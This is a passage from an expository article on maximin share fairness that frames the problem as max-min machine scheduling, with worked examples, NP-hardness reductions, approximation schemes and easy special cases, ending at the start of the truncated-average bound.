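# Computing maximin share values: NP-hardness, approximation schemes and their use in fair allocation

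## Maximin shares as a scheduling problem

The maximin share is a fairness standard for dividing items that cannot be split, such as houses, paintings, hospital shifts or seats on a university course. Each person with a claim to the items, called an agent in the literature, imagines sorting all of them into as many bundles as there are agents and then picking last. In the worst case, she gets the bundle she values least. Her maximin share is the value of that bundle when she sorts the items to make it as valuable as possible.

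Two older fairness standards cannot always be met when items are indivisible. Proportionality entitles each of n agents to 1/n of the total value, as she measures it, and envy-freeness requires that nobody prefer another agent's bundle. If three heirs inherit one house, two of them get nothing, and as Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang point out in *Fair Enough* (2018), no allocation of a single item is even approximately fair by either standard. Every allocation of the house does give each heir her maximin share, because however she sorts one house into three bundles, two are empty and her share is zero.

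The maximin share comes from economics. In *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, Budish (2011) looked for a way to assign course schedules to students without using money, and needed a test of whether an outcome was fair. The idea built on concepts that Hervé Moulin had published in 1990. The working version of the paper (Budish 2008) illustrates it with two agents, each with room for two objects, who must divide a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock. An agent who divides them puts the big diamond with the ugly rock and the small diamond with the pretty rock. Her share is the second bundle. If one agent instead chooses first, he takes both diamonds and the other agent falls below her share. Sylvain Bouveret and Michel Lemaître later restated the idea for agents who assign numerical values to items, which is the version computer scientists study.

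### The definitions, and an example with six items

Let n be the number of agents and m the number of items. Agent i has a valuation vᵢ, which gives every bundle of items a number. The valuation is additive if a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its items:

vᵢ(S) = sum of vᵢ(j) over all items j in S.

Additivity ignores that a left shoe and a right shoe are worth more together than apart, and that a second umbrella is worth less than the first. Kurokawa and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that people find it hard to state values for combinations, and that some working tools therefore ask only for item values. On Spliddit, a fair-division website that two of the three helped to build, each user spreads a fixed pool of points over the items. Research on other valuations includes *Toward Constant-Factor Maximin Share Guarantees for Subadditive Valuations* (Li and Sun, 2026),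 which studies agents for whom a bundle is never worth more than its parts taken separately. It remains open whether one can always promise such agents a constant fraction of their shares. The link to scheduling depends on additivity, though, because the load of a machine is the sum of the processing times of its jobs.

With an additive valuation in hand, the maximin share of agent i is

MMSᵢ = max over all partitions (B₁, …, Bₙ) of the items of min { vᵢ(B₁), …, vᵢ(Bₙ) }.

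The inner minimum is agent i's value for the worst bundle in a given partition, and the outer maximum ranges over all partitions of the m items into n bundles. A partition that attains the maximum is a maximin partition for agent i, who may have several.

Suppose three agents divide six items, which one of the agents values at 13, 9, 9, 6, 6 and 6. She can form the bundles {13, 6}, {9, 6} and {9, 6}, worth 19, 15 and 15, so her maximin share is at least 15. The total value of 49 is enough for three bundles worth 16 each, but the item worth 13 rules this out. If it is alone in its bundle, that bundle is worth only 13. If it is bundled with anything else, the bundle is worth at least 19, which leaves at most 30 for the other two bundles, so one of them is worth at most 15. Her maximin share is therefore exactly 15.

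The numbers come from Korf's (2010) *Objective Functions for Multi-Way Number Partitioning*, a paper on dividing a list of integers into groups with nearly equal sums. The share, 15, is below the average bundle, 16⅓, because of the size of the items. If the agent could divide them, she would make three equal bundles.

### From one agent's share to an allocation for everyone

A maximin partition is hypothetical and involves only one agent, whereas an allocation is a partition (A₁, …, Aₙ) in which agent i actually receives Aᵢ. An allocation is an MMS allocation if every agent gets at least her own maximin share, meaning vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ MMSᵢ for every i. It is an α-MMS allocation, for a fraction α, if every agent gets at least α times her share.

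When all agents have the same valuation, an MMS allocation always exists, since any maximin partition is one. Two agents can also always find one by a version of cut-and-choose. The first agent divides the items into a maximin partition under her own valuation, and the second takes the bundle he prefers. Either bundle gives the first agent at least her maximin share. The second gets at least half of his total value, which is at least his maximin share because the worse of two bundles is never worth more than half.

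With three or more agents, an MMS allocation may not exist. Kurokawa and colleagues construct, for every n ≥ 3, items and additive valuations that admit none. They call the result surprising because several research groups had searched by computer for a counterexample without finding one. *A tight negative example for MMS fair allocations* (Feige, Sapir and Tauber, 2021) gives a much smaller instance, with three agents and nine items arranged in a three-by-three grid. The rows form a maximin partition for the first agent, and the columns form one for the second. The third agent's maximin partition consists of a pair of items, a diagonal of three, and the remaining four. Each of these bundles is worth exactly 40 to the agent who formed it, so all three shares are 40. The second and third agents both value the bottom row at 42 and each of the other rows at 39, so if each agent gets one row,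 at least one of these two gets only 39. The partition into columns and the third agent's partition create the same kind of conflict, and a short case analysis shows that every other allocation also leaves some agent with 39 or less.

The loss in that instance is one fortieth. *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations* (Ezra and Garbuz, 2026) has since given an instance with four agents and eleven items in which no allocation gives every agent more than 20/21 of her share. Kurokawa and colleagues proved that an allocation giving everyone at least two thirds of their share always exists, and later work has raised the fraction. These results are stated as fractions of the shares, and many of the algorithms behind them begin by computing or estimating each agent's share separately.

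### Items as jobs, bundles as machines

The only valuation in the formula for MMSᵢ is vᵢ. As Amanatidis, Markakis and colleagues (2018) point out in *Approximation Algorithms for Computing Maximin Share Allocations*, the other agents therefore affect the calculation only through their number. We can compute a single share as if all n agents were copies of agent i, so the difficulties of fair division among people with different tastes don't arise.

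Computing a maximin share is equivalent to an old problem from scheduling theory, usually called max-min scheduling or machine covering. There are m jobs and n identical machines. Job j takes time pⱼ and must run entirely on one machine. The load of a machine is the total time of its jobs, and the task is to assign the jobs so that the smallest load is as large as possible. *Tight Maximin Share Guarantees of EFX and PMMS* (2026) defines the optimal covering value as the maximum of ℓ_min(S) over all schedules S, where ℓ_min(S) is the smallest load under S. Setting pⱼ = vᵢ(j) gives the formula for the maximin share.

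| Fair division, for agent i | Scheduling |
|---|---|
| item j | job j |
| value vᵢ(j) | processing time pⱼ |
| bundle | machine |
| value of a bundle | load of a machine |
| maximin partition | schedule that maximises the smallest load |
| maximin share | the smallest load under that schedule |

The machines are identical because the same agent judges every bundle by the same valuation. An item worth 13 to her adds 13 to any bundle, just as a 13-hour job takes 13 hours on any machine. The six-item example corresponds to scheduling jobs of 13, 9, 9, 6, 6 and 6 hours on three machines, and the best schedule keeps every machine busy for at least 15 hours.

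Since the translation changes only the names, any exact or approximate algorithm for one problem solves the other with the same accuracy, and any hardness proof for one applies to the other. Scheduling papers usually write n for the number of jobs and m for the number of machines, the reverse of the convention in fair division, so a running time taken from one field needs n and m swapped before it is used in the other.

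Maximizing the load of the least loaded machine also has applications outside fair allocation. Alon, Azar and colleagues, in *Approximation Schemes for Scheduling on Parallel Machines*, mention sequencing maintenance work on modular gas turbine aircraft engines. Skutella and Verschae, in *A Robust PTAS for Machine Covering and Packing*, describe a storage network that keeps several full copies of the same data, each on its own group of disks. The network can hold only as much data as its smallest group, so the disks, which differ in size, should be distributed to make the smallest group's total capacity as large as possible. The disks are the jobs and the groups are the machines.

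The equivalence holds for the share of one agent. Finding a good allocation for agents with different valuations is another problem, in which the same job can take longer on one machine than on another. One version, called the Santa Claus problem, is to maximise the value that the least happy agent gets. When the agents are identical, this is the same as computing a maximin share, but Amanatidis and colleagues note that the two problems otherwise behave very differently.

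### The smallest load and the largest load

Max-min scheduling is related to the better-known problem of makespan minimisation, which assigns jobs to identical machines so that the largest load is as small as possible and the last machine finishes as early as possible. Both goals push towards equal loads, but they are different problems.

With two machines, maximising the smaller load and minimising the larger load are the same problem. Let T be the total processing time and let a ≤ b be the two loads. Every schedule has a + b = T, so b = T − a, and a schedule that maximises a also minimises b. The six items can be split into {13, 6, 6} and {9, 9, 6}, worth 25 and 24. Their total, 49, is odd, so no partition is more balanced, and this one is optimal for both goals.

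With three bundles, minimizing the largest load is no longer equivalent to maximizing the smallest, and no partition of the six items does both. The partition {13}, {9, 9}, {6, 6, 6} has loads 13, 18 and 18. In any partition with every load below 19, the item worth 13 is alone, because adding even a 6 brings its bundle to 19. The other five items are worth 36 in total, so one of the two remaining bundles gets at least 18. The smallest possible makespan is therefore 18, and every partition that attains it has a smallest load of 13. A partition that attains the maximin share of 15 must put another item with the 13, so its largest load is at least 19.

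| Partition | Loads | Smallest load | Largest load |
|---|---|---|---|
| {13, 6}, {9, 6}, {9, 6} | 19, 15, 15 | 15 (best possible) | 19 |
| {13}, {9, 9}, {6, 6, 6} | 13, 18, 18 | 13 | 18 (best possible) |

The three loads still have a fixed total, but the largest no longer determines the smallest. From the first partition to the second, the largest load falls by 1, the smallest falls by 2, and the middle one rises by 3. Korf published the example partly as a correction. Korf's earlier papers had assumed that minimising the largest sum also minimises the difference between the largest and smallest sums. This is also false for three or more bundles. In the table, the first partition has a difference of 4, while the second, whose largest sum is smaller, has a difference of 5. To get examples with more than three bundles, Korf adds one item of value 16 or 17 for each additional bundle.

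*Simultaneous approximation for scheduling problems* (Wan 2013) gives instances on which the goals differ for every number of machines from three upwards, each with one big job and two groups of smaller ones. It also bounds how far the goals can differ by comparing, for each k, the sum of a schedule's k largest loads with the smallest such sum that any schedule could achieve. On three machines, some schedule is always within a factor of √5 − 1 (about 1.24) of the smallest sum for every k at once, and on four or more machines some schedule is always within a factor of 3/2.

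The sum of the k largest loads is the makespan when k = 1 and the total minus the smallest load when k = n − 1. A schedule can do well on the latter and still have a very low smallest load. Even an exact solution to the makespan problem can leave a bundle empty. For example, with three bundles and items worth 2, 1 and 1, some bundle must contain the 2, so the makespan is at least 2. The partitions {2}, {1, 1}, {} and {2}, {1}, {1} both attain it, but only the second gives every bundle at least the maximin share, which is 1. An algorithm for makespan may return either partition, so an agent who wants her share needs an algorithm designed for the smallest load.

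The second partition in the table, {13}, {9, 9}, {6, 6, 6}, is also an equilibrium in game theory when each job belongs to a selfish player who wants to be on a machine with as little total load as possible. A schedule is an equilibrium if no player gains by moving. *Tight Maximin Share Guarantees of EFX and PMMS* states that this holds exactly when removing any job from its machine leaves that machine with a load no greater than the smallest load in the schedule. Here, removing a 9 leaves 9 and removing a 6 leaves 12, both below 13. Selfish players can therefore get stuck at a smallest load of 13 when 15 was possible, a ratio of 15/13. The price of anarchy is the worst such ratio over all instances, and the paper connects it, for each fixed number of agents, with the fraction of the maximin share that certain nearly envy-free allocations guarantee.

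Goods are items that everyone values at zero or more, and chores are items that everyone values at zero or less, such as cleaning duties. For chores, the matching scheduling problem is makespan. The definition of the maximin share is the same, but the worst bundle is now the most burdensome one. Suppose the six numbers are hours of unpleasant work, so that the items are worth −13, −9, −9, −6, −6 and −6. The agent makes the heaviest bundle as light as possible by choosing {13}, {9, 9}, {6, 6, 6}, so her maximin share is −18. *Approximation Algorithms for Max-Min Share Allocations of Indivisible Chores and Goods* (Aziz, Rauchecker and colleagues, 2016) states that, for additive valuations, the maximin share of the chores is minus the smallest possible makespan for the same items with their signs reversed. This holds because the minimum of a list of negated numbers is minus the maximum of the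 original list, and the outer maximum becomes a minimum in the same way. *An Algorithmic Framework for Approximating Maximin Share Allocation of Chores* (2019) treats makespan scheduling as the special case of chore allocation in which all agents have the same valuation.

Reversing the signs determines the value of a share but little else. For example, Aziz and colleagues give one set of valuations that has an MMS allocation when the items are goods but not when they are chores, and another for which the opposite holds.

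### Hardness and precision

With six items, one can find the maximin share by listing all the partitions. With sixty items and three bundles there are more than 10²⁷ partitions, so a useful algorithm has to avoid listing them. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The length is the number of digits needed to write the problem down.

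The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. "Is this agent's maximin share at least 15?" is one of them, because a partition into three bundles each worth at least 15 proves the answer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every question in NP. An NP-hard question that belongs to NP is NP-complete. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. Amanatidis and colleagues note that deciding whether a maximin share reaches a given number is NP-complete.

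An NP-hard problem is weakly or strongly NP-hard, depending on whether it is hard only when the numbers may be very large. With two bundles, an algorithm can keep a table of all the sums that subsets of the items attain, update it as it reads each item, and then pick the attainable sum closest to half the total. For the six items, this takes six passes over a table of 50 entries, for the sums from 0 to 49. The method is fast when the total is small, but a total with twenty digits needs a table with around 10²⁰ entries. Problems that are hard only because of such large numbers are weakly NP-hard. The standard example is splitting integers into two groups of equal sum, which was among the 21 problems that Richard Karp originally proved NP-complete (Schreiber, Korf and Moffitt, 2018, *Optimal Multi-Way Number Partitioning*).

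A strongly NP-hard problem stays NP-hard even when no value exceeds some fixed power of the number of items, so tabulating the possible sums does not solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Skutella and Verschae note that max-min scheduling and makespan minimisation are both strongly NP-hard when the number of machines can grow with the input. Aziz and colleagues likewise state that computing an MMS allocation is weakly NP-hard with two agents and strongly NP-hard in general, for both goods and chores. The reduction they sketch uses agents with identical valuations, so it also applies to computing one agent's share.

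The usual response to hardness is to accept a small error. Fix a number ε between 0 and 1 and ask for a partition whose worst bundle is worth at least (1 − ε) times the maximin share. In the six-item example, ε = 0.2 asks for a worst bundle of at least 12, and {13}, {9, 9}, {6, 6, 6} is good enough. With ε = 0.1 the worst bundle must reach 13.5, and only a partition that attains the full 15 will do. (For makespan the corresponding demand is a largest load of at most 1 + ε times the optimum.)

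An approximation scheme is a family of algorithms, one for every ε, and there are three grades based on how the running time depends on ε. In a polynomial-time approximation scheme, or PTAS, the time is polynomial in the input for each fixed ε, but the exponent may grow as ε shrinks, as in m^(1/ε). In an efficient scheme, or EPTAS, the exponent is fixed and ε affects only the factor multiplying the polynomial, as in 2^(1/ε) · m, though this factor may be enormous. In a fully polynomial scheme, or FPTAS, the time is also polynomial in 1/ε, as in m²/ε. Every FPTAS is an EPTAS and every EPTAS is a PTAS. These three formulas are only illustrations, and they give the following step counts.

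| Scheme | Example of a running time | 100 items, ε = 0.1 | 200 items, ε = 0.1 | 100 items, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTAS | m^(1/ε) | 10²⁰ | about 10²³ | 10⁴⁰ |
| EPTAS | 2^(1/ε) · m | about 100,000 | about 200,000 | about 100 million |
| FPTAS | m²/ε | 100,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |

Gerhard Woeginger published a PTAS for max-min scheduling in 1997. Amanatidis and colleagues observe that it also approximates maximin shares without modification, because the two problems are identical. Alon and colleagues later gave an EPTAS for a class of scheduling objectives that includes this one. Its running time is linear in the number of jobs for fixed ε, with a constant factor that grows exponentially with 1/ε.

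Computing the maximin share is strongly NP-hard, so it has no FPTAS unless P = NP. Suppose all the values are integers with total T, and run an FPTAS with ε = 1/(T + 1). The share is at most T, so the error is less than 1. Since every bundle has an integer value, the worst bundle must then attain the share exactly. For the six items, ε = 1/50 and the worst bundle must be worth at least 14.7, so it is worth 15. The running time would be polynomial in m and T, so the FPTAS would solve the problem exactly in polynomial time whenever T is polynomially bounded in m. This is possible for a strongly NP-hard problem only if P = NP.

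## Why an exact share is NP-hard to compute

Deciding whether an agent's maximin share is at least a given number k is in NP, because a partition into n bundles worth at least k each proves a "yes" answer and can be checked with at most m additions and n comparisons. A "no" answer means that every partition has a bundle worth less than k, and there is no known way to prove this briefly in all cases.

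A fast algorithm for the yes-or-no question would also compute the share itself. If the values are integers with total A, the share is an integer between 0 and A/n, and binary search finds it in fewer than seventy questions even when A has twenty digits. The same algorithm would also find a maximin partition. Once the agent knows her share k, and k is positive, she merges two items into a single item worth their sum and asks whether the share is still k. If it is, she keeps them merged, and if not, she separates them permanently. After she has tried every pair, exactly n items remain, and they are the bundles of a maximin partition. If more remained, some maximin partition would have two of them in one bundle, and merging those two would have left the share at k. Answering the question, computing the share and finding the partition are therefore equally hard, up to a polynomial factor in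 the running time.

### Two bundles

Partition, the standard weakly NP-hard problem, is to decide whether a list of positive integers can be split into two groups with equal sums. We can turn it into a question about a share by making each integer the value of one item, setting n = 2, and asking whether the share is at least half the total. The worse of two bundles is never worth more than half the total, so the share equals half exactly when the list splits evenly.

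The list 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 has total 10. The bundles {3, 2} and {2, 1, 1, 1} are worth 5 each, so the share is 5 and the answer to Partition is yes. The list 3, 3, 3, 1 also has total 10, but its subsets can only sum to 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 or 10. Since none sums to 5, the best partition is {3, 1} and {3, 3}, the share is 4, and the answer is no.

An algorithm that computed shares in polynomial time would thus decide Partition in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. *Improved Maximin Share Approximations for Chores by Bin Packing* (2024) calls the reduction straightforward. Gupta and Seetharaman (2026), in *The Existence of Maximin Share Allocations is Δ₂ᴾ-complete*, credit Bouveret and Lemaître with showing that computing a share is NP-hard even for two agents with identical valuations.

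The problem remains NP-hard for any fixed number of bundles n above 2. Adding n − 2 items, each worth half the total of the original list, makes the average bundle worth half that total. The share reaches this amount only if every bundle is worth exactly this much, so each added item must fill a bundle by itself and the original list must split evenly between the other two.

### The table of loads

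Tabulating the attainable sums solves Partition quickly when the integers are small. The same method works for any fixed number of bundles, so there too the problem is hard only when the numbers are large.

The algorithm goes through the items one at a time and keeps a list of all the load vectors it can reach, where a load vector records the current value of each of the n bundles. It starts with n empty bundles. For each new item, it takes every vector on the list and forms n new ones by adding the item's value to each bundle in turn. After the last item, it picks the vector whose smallest entry is largest, and the share is that smallest entry. If it also stores which bundle received the latest item, it can trace back to a maximin partition.

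With two bundles, the first load determines the second, so one number per vector is enough. For the list 3, 3, 3, 1, the first load can be 0 or 3 after one item, 0, 3 or 6 after two, and 0, 3, 6 or 9 after three. The final item makes 1, 4, 7 and 10 possible too. A first load of 4 leaves 6 for the other bundle, and no other split has a larger minimum.

The algorithm saves work by keeping only one of the partitions that lead to the same load vector. Any n − 1 loads determine the last one, so if the total value is A, the list never holds more than (A + 1)ⁿ⁻¹ vectors, and the running time is on the order of n · m · Aⁿ⁻¹. Jansen and Kahler (2022) state this bound for makespan in *On the Complexity of Scheduling Problems* and attribute it to Lawler and Moore, who published their algorithm in 1969. The bound also applies to the maximin share, which can be read from the same list of reachable load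 vectors.

With sixty items worth at most 100 each and three bundles, the total value is at most 6,000, so there are about 18 million possible pairs of loads for the first two bundles. Sixty passes over these pairs, with three choices at each, take about 3 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. If the values have twenty digits instead, there are around 10⁴³ possible pairs, and the table is far too large to fill in.

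The bound Aⁿ⁻¹ grows exponentially with the number of bundles. With ten bundles and a total of 6,000, it is already about 10³⁴, although none of the numbers is large.

### Rounding the values

If an agent accepts a small relative error, the last digits of large values can be rounded away. For a fixed number of bundles, this rounding turns the table into an FPTAS. *Covering selfish machines* (Epstein and van Stee, 2018) gives such a scheme for machines that may run at different speeds. Computing a maximin share is the special case in which all the speeds are equal.

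Suppose first that the agent has a guess g for her share. She chooses the unit

u = εg / m

and replaces each value v by v/u, rounded up to an integer. For convenience let 1/ε be an integer. She then runs the table on the rounded values with the target S = m/ε, and records any load above S simply as S, because more than enough is no better than enough.

If the share is at least g, this search succeeds. Some partition then has n bundles each worth at least g, and rounding up cannot lower a load, so every rounded load in that partition is at least g/u = m/ε = S.

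Conversely, suppose the search finds a partition in which every rounded load is at least S. Rounding added less than one unit to each item, and no bundle holds more than m items. The true value of each bundle is therefore at least

u · (S − m) = εg/m · (m/ε − m) = (1 − ε) g.

Suppose four items are worth 3,000,019, 3,000,007, 2,999,981 and 1,000,003, and the agent divides them into two bundles. The exact share is 4,000,022, reached by bundling the first item with the last. With g = 4,000,000 and ε = 0.1, the unit is 100,000, the values round up to 31, 31, 30 and 11, and the target is 40. The search may return the bundles {30, 11} and {31, 31}, since 41 meets the target. The true value of {30, 11} is 3,999,984, which is 38 less than the share. The exact table needs entries for loads of the first bundle from 0 to 10,000,010, while the rounded table has 41 × 41 = 1,681 entries.

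It remains to find a good guess. Epstein and van Stee start from an estimate that is within a factor n of the best possible smallest load. (With identical machines, they note, Woeginger showed that giving each job to the currently least loaded machine is enough for that.) Rescale the values so that the share lies between 1 and n, and try the guesses 1, 1 + ε, 1 + 2ε and so on up to n. A binary search needs only about log₂(n/ε) runs of the table to find a guess g that succeeds while g + ε fails. The failure proves that the share is below g + ε, so the partition found for g has a worst bundle of at least

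(1 − ε) g ≥ (1 − ε)(MMS − ε) ≥ (1 − 2ε) MMS,

where the last step uses MMS ≥ 1. To get a total error of 10 per cent, she runs the method with ε = 0.05. A sharper starting estimate, such as the truncated average, shortens the search but does not change the calculation.

The table has at most (m/ε + 1)ⁿ entries, and the algorithm goes through it once per item, with n choices at each entry. One run therefore takes on the order of n · m · (m/ε + 1)ⁿ steps. For fixed n this is polynomial in m and 1/ε, and the size of the values affects only the time needed to handle their digits. The running time still grows exponentially with the number of bundles. With sixty items, ten bundles and ε = 0.1, the table can have about 6 × 10²⁷ entries.

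### When the number of bundles is part of the input

Unless P = NP, no algorithm can avoid the n in that exponent and still run in time polynomial in 1/ε. The proof uses 3-Partition, a problem related to Partition. The input is a list of 3n integers with total nT, each strictly between T/4 and T/2, and the task is to decide whether the list divides into n groups that each sum to T. Michael Garey and David Johnson proved in the 1970s that 3-Partition is strongly NP-complete, so it stays hard even if T is at most a fixed power of n.

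The reduction again turns each integer into an item of that value, now with n bundles. The bundles are worth T on average, so the share is at most T, and it equals T exactly when every bundle is worth T. A bundle worth T must hold three items, because any two are worth less than T and any four are worth more. The share is therefore T if the list has a 3-partition and at most T − 1 otherwise.

Two lists with n = 3 and T = 20 show how close the cases can be.

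| Values | Best partition | Bundle values | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, 7, 7, 7, 6, 6, 6, 6 | {8, 6, 6}, {7, 7, 6}, {7, 7, 6} | 20, 20, 20 | 20 |
| 9, 7, 7, 7, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | {9, 6, 6}, {7, 7, 6}, {7, 6, 6} | 21, 20, 19 | 19 |

In the second list, the item worth 9 needs two others that sum to 11, and the two smallest already sum to 12.

The reduction uses the numbers from the 3-Partition instance unchanged as item values. 3-Partition is NP-hard even when those numbers are small, so computing the maximin share is strongly NP-hard.

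An algorithm with relative error below 1/T can distinguish the two possible answers, T and T − 1. Because T is small on the hard instances, an FPTAS would decide 3-Partition in polynomial time. For the lists in the table, any error below 5 per cent is enough to distinguish the two answers.

The argument does not contradict the FPTAS for a fixed number of bundles. The hard lists in that case come from Partition and contain numbers that are exponentially large in their number of digits, so separating neighbouring integers would require an exponentially large 1/ε. The argument also does not rule out a PTAS or an EPTAS. With ε = 1/(T + 1), a running time like m^(1/ε) or 2^(1/ε) · m is exponential in T, and an exponential-time algorithm for 3-Partition is consistent with its NP-hardness.

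Gupta and Seetharaman use the same kind of gap to rule out an FPTAS for computing the largest fraction of their shares that all agents can receive at once.

### Mixing goods and chores

Everything so far concerns goods. When some items are goods and others are chores, even a very rough approximation can be NP-hard to find.

The reduction takes a list of integers from Partition and multiplies each by 3, which does not affect whether the list splits evenly. If the new total is odd, the answer to Partition is no. Otherwise, let the total be 2T. Each number becomes the value of a good, and the reduction adds two chores worth −(T − 1) each. The agent divides these items into two bundles. All items together are worth 2T − 2(T − 1) = 2, so the share is at most 1. It is at least 0 because the agent can put every item into one bundle and leave the other empty.

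If the goods can be split evenly, she puts one chore with each half, so both bundles are worth T − (T − 1) = 1 and the share is 1.

If the share is positive, both bundles have positive integer values that sum to 2, so each is worth exactly 1. The two chores cannot be in the same bundle, because the other bundle would then contain only goods and its value would be a multiple of 3. Each bundle therefore holds one chore and goods worth T, so the goods split evenly.

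So the share is 1 if the list splits and 0 if it does not. Without the multiplication by 3, the share could be 1 even when the list does not split. For example, the list 3, 3, 3, 1 does not split, but with two chores worth −4 each, the share is 1, from the bundles {1} and {3, 3, 3, −4, −4}. After the multiplication, the goods are worth 9, 9, 9 and 3, the chores are worth −14 each, and the share is 0.

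An algorithm that guarantees any positive fraction of the share, however small, must return two bundles of positive value when the share is 1, and no such bundles exist when the share is 0. Checking whether its worst bundle has positive value would therefore decide Partition, so no polynomial-time algorithm can give this guarantee unless P = NP. With goods alone, it is easy to check whether the share is positive, because this happens exactly when at least n items have positive value.

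Kulkarni, Mehta and Taki (2020) use this construction in *Indivisible Mixed Manna*, up to a change of scale. They keep the integers unchanged and give each chore a value of 1/4 minus half the total. Multiplying all their values by 4 gives the reduction above, with multiples of 4 in place of multiples of 3. They also show that the share is negative exactly when the total value of all the items is negative, so a negative share is easy to detect, but telling a zero share from a positive one is hard.

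With two bundles, removing a chore of cost c from one and adding a good worth c to the other raises the value of both by c. The mixed instance with goods 9, 9, 9, 3 and two chores of cost 14 is therefore equivalent to an instance with goods 9, 9, 9, 3, 14, 14, except that both bundles are worth 28 more in the all-goods version. The share in that version is 28. The same change gives a share of 29 for the tripled list that does split, 9, 3, 3, 6, 6, 3. Telling 28 from 29 requires a relative error below 1/29, but subtracting 28 from both gives mixed shares of 0 and 1, so a small relative error in the larger share becomes a huge one in the mixed share.

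Kulkarni and colleagues identify two conditions that together allow a PTAS. First, the number of agents is constant. Second, the absolute value of each agent's total for all items is at least a constant fraction of the smaller of her total for goods and the absolute value of her total for chores. They state that if either condition is dropped, approximation within any factor is NP-hard, even for identical agents. The reduction above has two agents and violates only the second condition.

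For the case with many agents, the proof adds n − 2 small goods to the Partition instance, each worth as much as the average bundle, and chooses n large enough to meet the condition on totals. As written, the proof has a gap, because n must grow in proportion to the integers in the list, so the new instance has exponentially many items when the integers have many digits. Reducing from 3-Partition instead closes the gap. Given an instance with q groups and target T, the new reduction multiplies the integers and T by 3, then adds q chores worth −(T − 1) and n − q goods worth 1. The average bundle is worth 1, so a positive share again forces every bundle to be worth exactly 1. A bundle without a chore must then consist of a single good worth 1. There are only n − q of these goods and at least n − q bundles without a chore, so the q chores are in q different bundles, each with goods worth T.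 Since 3-Partition remains NP-hard when T is polynomially bounded, n can be kept polynomial.

The following year, Kulkarni, Mehta and Taki (2021), in *On the PTAS for Maximin Shares in an Indivisible Mixed Manna*, gave a PTAS for any number of agents. It works when the absolute value of the share is at least 1/ρ times the smaller of the goods' total value and the chores' total cost, for some constant ρ. They extend the sign change to n bundles by replacing each chore of cost c with n − 1 goods worth c, and allowing no bundle to hold two copies of the same chore. The copies go to the n − 1 bundles without the chore, so every bundle's value rises by the total cost of the chores, C, and the new share is MMS + C. A relative error of ε′ in this sum is an absolute error of up to ε′(MMS + C). For a nonnegative share of at least C/ρ, this is at most ε′(1 + ρ) MMS, so running the algorithm with ε′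 = ε/(1 + ρ) is precise enough. In the two-bundle reduction, the share is 1 and C is 2(T − 1), so ρ would have to grow with the numbers and the method fails, as it must unless P = NP.

The survey *Mixed Fair Division* (2023) notes that this obstacle arises only when goods and chores are combined. Approximation schemes exist for computing the share when all items are chores, and when the items are a mix of indivisible and divisible goods.

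### Values for which the share is easy

The reductions need lists of values with a complicated arithmetic structure. Many valuations have none.

If every item is worth 0 or 1 and c items are worth 1, the share is c/n rounded down. Dealing those c items out in turn gives every bundle at least this value. No partition can do better, because the worst bundle's value is a whole number and cannot exceed the average, c/n.

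With two arbitrary values a and b, counting still works, although the formula does not. *Maximin Shares with Lower Quotas* (2026) points out that a dynamic program needs to know only the number of agents and how many items of each value are left. Let F(j, x, y) be the best worst bundle when x items worth a and y items worth b go into j bundles. To compute it, try every way to fill one bundle with x′ and y′ items, and use F(j − 1, x − x′, y − y′) for the rest:

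F(j, x, y) = max over x′, y′ of min { ax′ + by′, F(j − 1, x − x′, y − y′) }.

With thirty items of each value, the table has only 31 × 31 = 961 combinations of counts for each j, however many digits a and b have. Teh (2026), in *Maximin Share Allocations Beyond Weakly Lexicographic Valuations*, credits Nguyen and Rothe with the polynomial-time method for any bounded number of distinct values. The number must be bounded because each additional value adds another count to the table and raises the exponent of m.

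An exact share can be computed in polynomial time even with many distinct item values, if each value divides the next larger one, as with coins worth 1, 5, 10 and 50. Such valuations are called factored, and Ebadian, Peters and Shah (2021) showed in *How to Fairly Allocate Easy and Difficult Chores* how to compute their shares. One way is to assign the items from most to least valuable, always to the bundle worth least so far. When the items worth 5 come up, every bundle is worth a multiple of 5, so these items can fill the gaps between bundles exactly. Without divisibility, this rule can fail. With values 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 and two bundles, it puts the threes in different bundles and ends with bundles worth 7 and 5, while {3, 3} and {2, 2, 2} are worth 6 each.

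The share is also easy to compute for weakly lexicographic valuations, where items fall into classes of equal value and a single item is worth more than all the items in lower classes together. Suppose the top class has c items, and let r be the remainder when c is divided by n. The agent spreads the top items as evenly as possible over the n bundles, so r bundles get one more than the rest. Those r bundles will be worth more than the others however the lower classes are divided, so she sets them aside and divides the lower classes among the remaining n − r bundles in the same way. For example, sixty items worth 1, 2, 4, ..., 2⁵⁹ have values of up to eighteen digits, but with three bundles the two largest items each get their own bundle and the rest go together. The share is 2⁵⁸ − 1.

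Teh combines these patterns by allowing an agent's less valuable items to have, after rescaling, values in {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} or in one of two similar families, with any number of lexicographic classes above them. The algorithm computes all the shares and an exact MMS allocation in time proportional to nm log²(2 + m), even when the agents disagree about which items belong to which class.

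## Bounds that can be computed quickly

An agent who cannot compute her maximin share exactly can still find upper and lower bounds on it with little more work than sorting the items.

The average bundle value is an upper bound on the maximin share, because the worst bundle can never be worth more than the average. For the six items worth 13, 9, 9, 6, 6 and 6, the average is 16⅓, slightly above the maximin share of 15.

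One very large item can make the average far larger than the maximin share. Skutella and Verschae give an example with two bundles and two items, worth 1 and K, where K is much larger than 1. The average is (K + 1)/2, but only one bundle can contain the large item, so the share is 1. The ratio of the average to the share therefore grows without limit as K increases.

### The truncated average

The large item has more value than one bundle needs, and its surplus cannot help any other bundle. The agent can therefore take such items out before she averages:

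1. Divide the total value of the remaining items by the number of remaining bundles.
2. If the most valuable remaining item exceeds this average, set it aside with a bundle of its own and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise stop. The current average is the truncated average, T.

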